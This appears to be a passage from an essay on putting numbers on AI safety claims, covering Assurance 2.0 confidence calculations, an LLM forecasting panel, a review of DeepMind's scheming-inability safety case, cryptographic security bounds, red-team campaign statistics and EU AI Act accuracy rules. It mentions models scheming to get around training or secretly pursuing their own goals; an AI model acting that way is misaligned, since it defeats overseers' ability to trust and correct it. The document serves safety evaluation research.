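Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a safety argument. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for checking an argument's logic and then combining the probabilities of its parts. They applied it to a published argument that an AI system cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. One claim in that argument is that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days.

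This claim depends on three others, to which Barrett and colleagues gave made-up probabilities for illustration:

- Monitoring detects every new attack within a day (0.6).
- The developer revises the safety case within five days (0.9).
- The developer takes the system offline within another day (0.8).

The argument also needs four linking assumptions, such as that a successful rehearsal of the shutdown shows what would happen in a real emergency. That makes seven components. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine them:

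product method: confidence = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₇

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − P₇)]

Multiplying the probabilities gave 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the second method gave a minimum confidence of zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, seven equally probable components would each need a probability of about 99.3%. This was only a small part of the full argument, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for events like a company's decision to shut down its own product.

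Barrett and colleagues also tested a way to produce the probabilities, based on the Delphi method. In that method, experts make forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

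The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the hacking argument. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training. Each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs.

This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are right, though Barrett and colleagues count it as an advantage. Fifty copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. Some questions also have no clear answer to forecast. For instance, the panel gave 69% to "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", with no time period and no definition of a serious attack.

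They also list several objections to combining the probabilities:

- The claims may depend on each other. One team with one budget might run both the monitoring and the shutdown.
- The methods treat all claims as equally important and don't allow for two independent arguments that support the same conclusion.
- A more thorough argument usually gets a lower score, because every additional claim brings some doubt.
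- Assessors can adjust the result by hand to correct for this, but then it depends on their judgement and is hard to reproduce.

Only the product formula requires the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues state that both formulas do. The other formula adds the doubts, and the probability that at least one claim is false can never exceed that sum. If the retailer is 90% sure of each of three claims, it can be at least 70% sure of all three, however they are related. The objection about thorough arguments applies to both methods.

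So the final percentage is a poor basis for a decision, as Bloomfield and Rushby also concluded for many practical cases. The individual estimates are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Where developers can measure a failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making it an explicit part of the argument, as the retailer does with its bound.

Reviewers can ask for less than a full calculation of confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot yet scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. The argument included no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. The reviewers recommend asking developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts they consider weakest. They also want someone to assess and explicitly accept the risk from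 any remaining doubts.

Reviewers may be highly confident in a claim even when the tests did little to raise their confidence. If they were 90% sure beforehand and 92% sure afterwards, the tests added two percentage points. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that researchers who weighed DeepMind's evidence this way found only weak support for the stronger claims, including the claim that the model lacked the stealth of top human experts.

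### The cryptographers' form of claim

Cryptographers make claims about every attacker within stated limits, including those using methods nobody has tried. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes how cryptographers define security as a game between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an adversary, who tries to break it. The rules specify what the adversary sees, what it may do and what counts as winning. The system is secure if every efficient adversary has at most a negligible chance of winning or, in games that a guess could win, at most a negligible advantage over guessing.

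With numbers, the claim is that an attacker who makes at most q queries succeeds with probability at most ε. For example, if an attacker can only guess a random 128-bit key and gets q guesses, then ε = q / 2¹²⁸, so a trillion guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. For real ciphers, cryptographers usually have to assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and the claim fails if someone finds an easy way to solve it.

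To make a claim of this kind about its assistant, the retailer would need three things:

- **Rules for the game.** The definition of a leak says what counts as winning. The retailer would also have to list the attacker's accounts, tools and knowledge.
- **An enforced limit on q.** The limit must cover all of an attacker's accounts together.
- **A bound on every query.** If no message can cause a leak with probability above p_max, whatever the attacker sent before, then ε is at most q × p_max.

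Nobody has the third kind of assurance for a language model's behaviour in general. Testing can't provide it, because tests cover only the prompts testers try, and researchers have no well-tested assumption about language models comparable to the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

Strong claims are possible in some special cases. Emde and colleagues' bound on the probability of a single exact reply holds for every prompt, so multiplying it by q gives a claim in the cryptographers' form. That claim doesn't cover other wordings of the reply. The retailer can also make a strong claim about records that its search code never gives to the model, because an attacker can get them through the assistant only by defeating the code or the login, or by guessing.

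*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, borrows another idea from cryptography. It compares the real system with an ideal one that never receives the forbidden information:

gap = | P(violation by the real system) − P(violation by the ideal system) |

If the ideal system never commits a violation, the gap is the real system's failure rate. This gives testers a precise definition of failure, but they still measure the rate with a particular set of attacks, so the result doesn't extend to all attackers.

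The retailer can make a more modest claim by treating each tester's whole set of conversations, or campaign, as one test. Suppose it hires 60 testers who work separately, gives each up to 100 conversations, and none of them obtains a record. At 95% confidence, a tester like these has at most a 4.9% chance of obtaining a record within 100 conversations. To get this below 1%, the retailer would need 299 campaigns without a success. Like a security claim in cryptography, this claim limits both the number of queries and the chance of success, but it covers only testers like these, not every attacker.

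### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their providers will have to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, those instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Providers must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, and any changes to the system that they had planned when it was first assessed. These requirements resemble the template's entries for operating conditions and changes.

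Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, a confidence level, a number of trials or a trial unit. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a provider could declare an accuracy of 99.9% without stating how many tests it ran. Even a correct accuracy figure can hide a rare failure. If the retailer's assistant leaked in 44 conversations a day, almost 99.9% of its conversations would still be free of leaks.

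These rules don't apply yet. The Act was originally due to apply in full by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

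The retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since answering questions about parcels isn't among the listed uses. The retailer could still follow Article 13 voluntarily and warn that leaks are more likely when two customers share a name or someone redirects a present.

### The case against numbers

Some people may prefer to avoid numerical claims, because a figure such as 0.11% looks more exact than the evidence behind it. The calculation allows for chance in which 3,000 conversations the retailer checked, but not for changes in customers' questions or for real leaks being harder to catch than planted ones. Either could matter more than the difference between 0.10% and 0.11%.

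Numbers are also easy to misuse in marketing. The retailer could advertise the bound as "99.9% leak-free", which sounds like a measured success rate and omits that the bound excludes attackers. Readers might also take "95% confidence" to mean that the assistant is 95% safe. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* argues that a safety claim should be judged by how people are likely to use it, whatever its authors intended. By that standard, the retailer shares responsibility for a foreseeable misreading.

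Leaving out the numbers doesn't solve either problem. "Fixed", "solved" and "safe" are stronger claims than "at most 0.11%", and nobody can check them. If the retailer states a bound and its conditions, an outside tester can try to refute it. Ten confirmed leaks in 3,000 new conversations would refute the bound, because a system with a leak rate of 0.11% would produce ten or more less than 0.3% of the time.

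The retailer can reduce false precision by rounding the bound up to "about one conversation in 900" and listing the assumptions that its calculation doesn't cover. Misleading advertising is harder to prevent. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page urges providers of high-risk systems to present their figures clearly and without misleading statements, but a recital only explains the law and doesn't create a duty. The retailer could have its engineers approve every public version of the claim and require even the shortest to keep the bound and the limit on who is trying:

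> We checked 3,000 ordinary conversations in November and found no leaks. There could still be up to 44 a day. We have not tested deliberate attacks.
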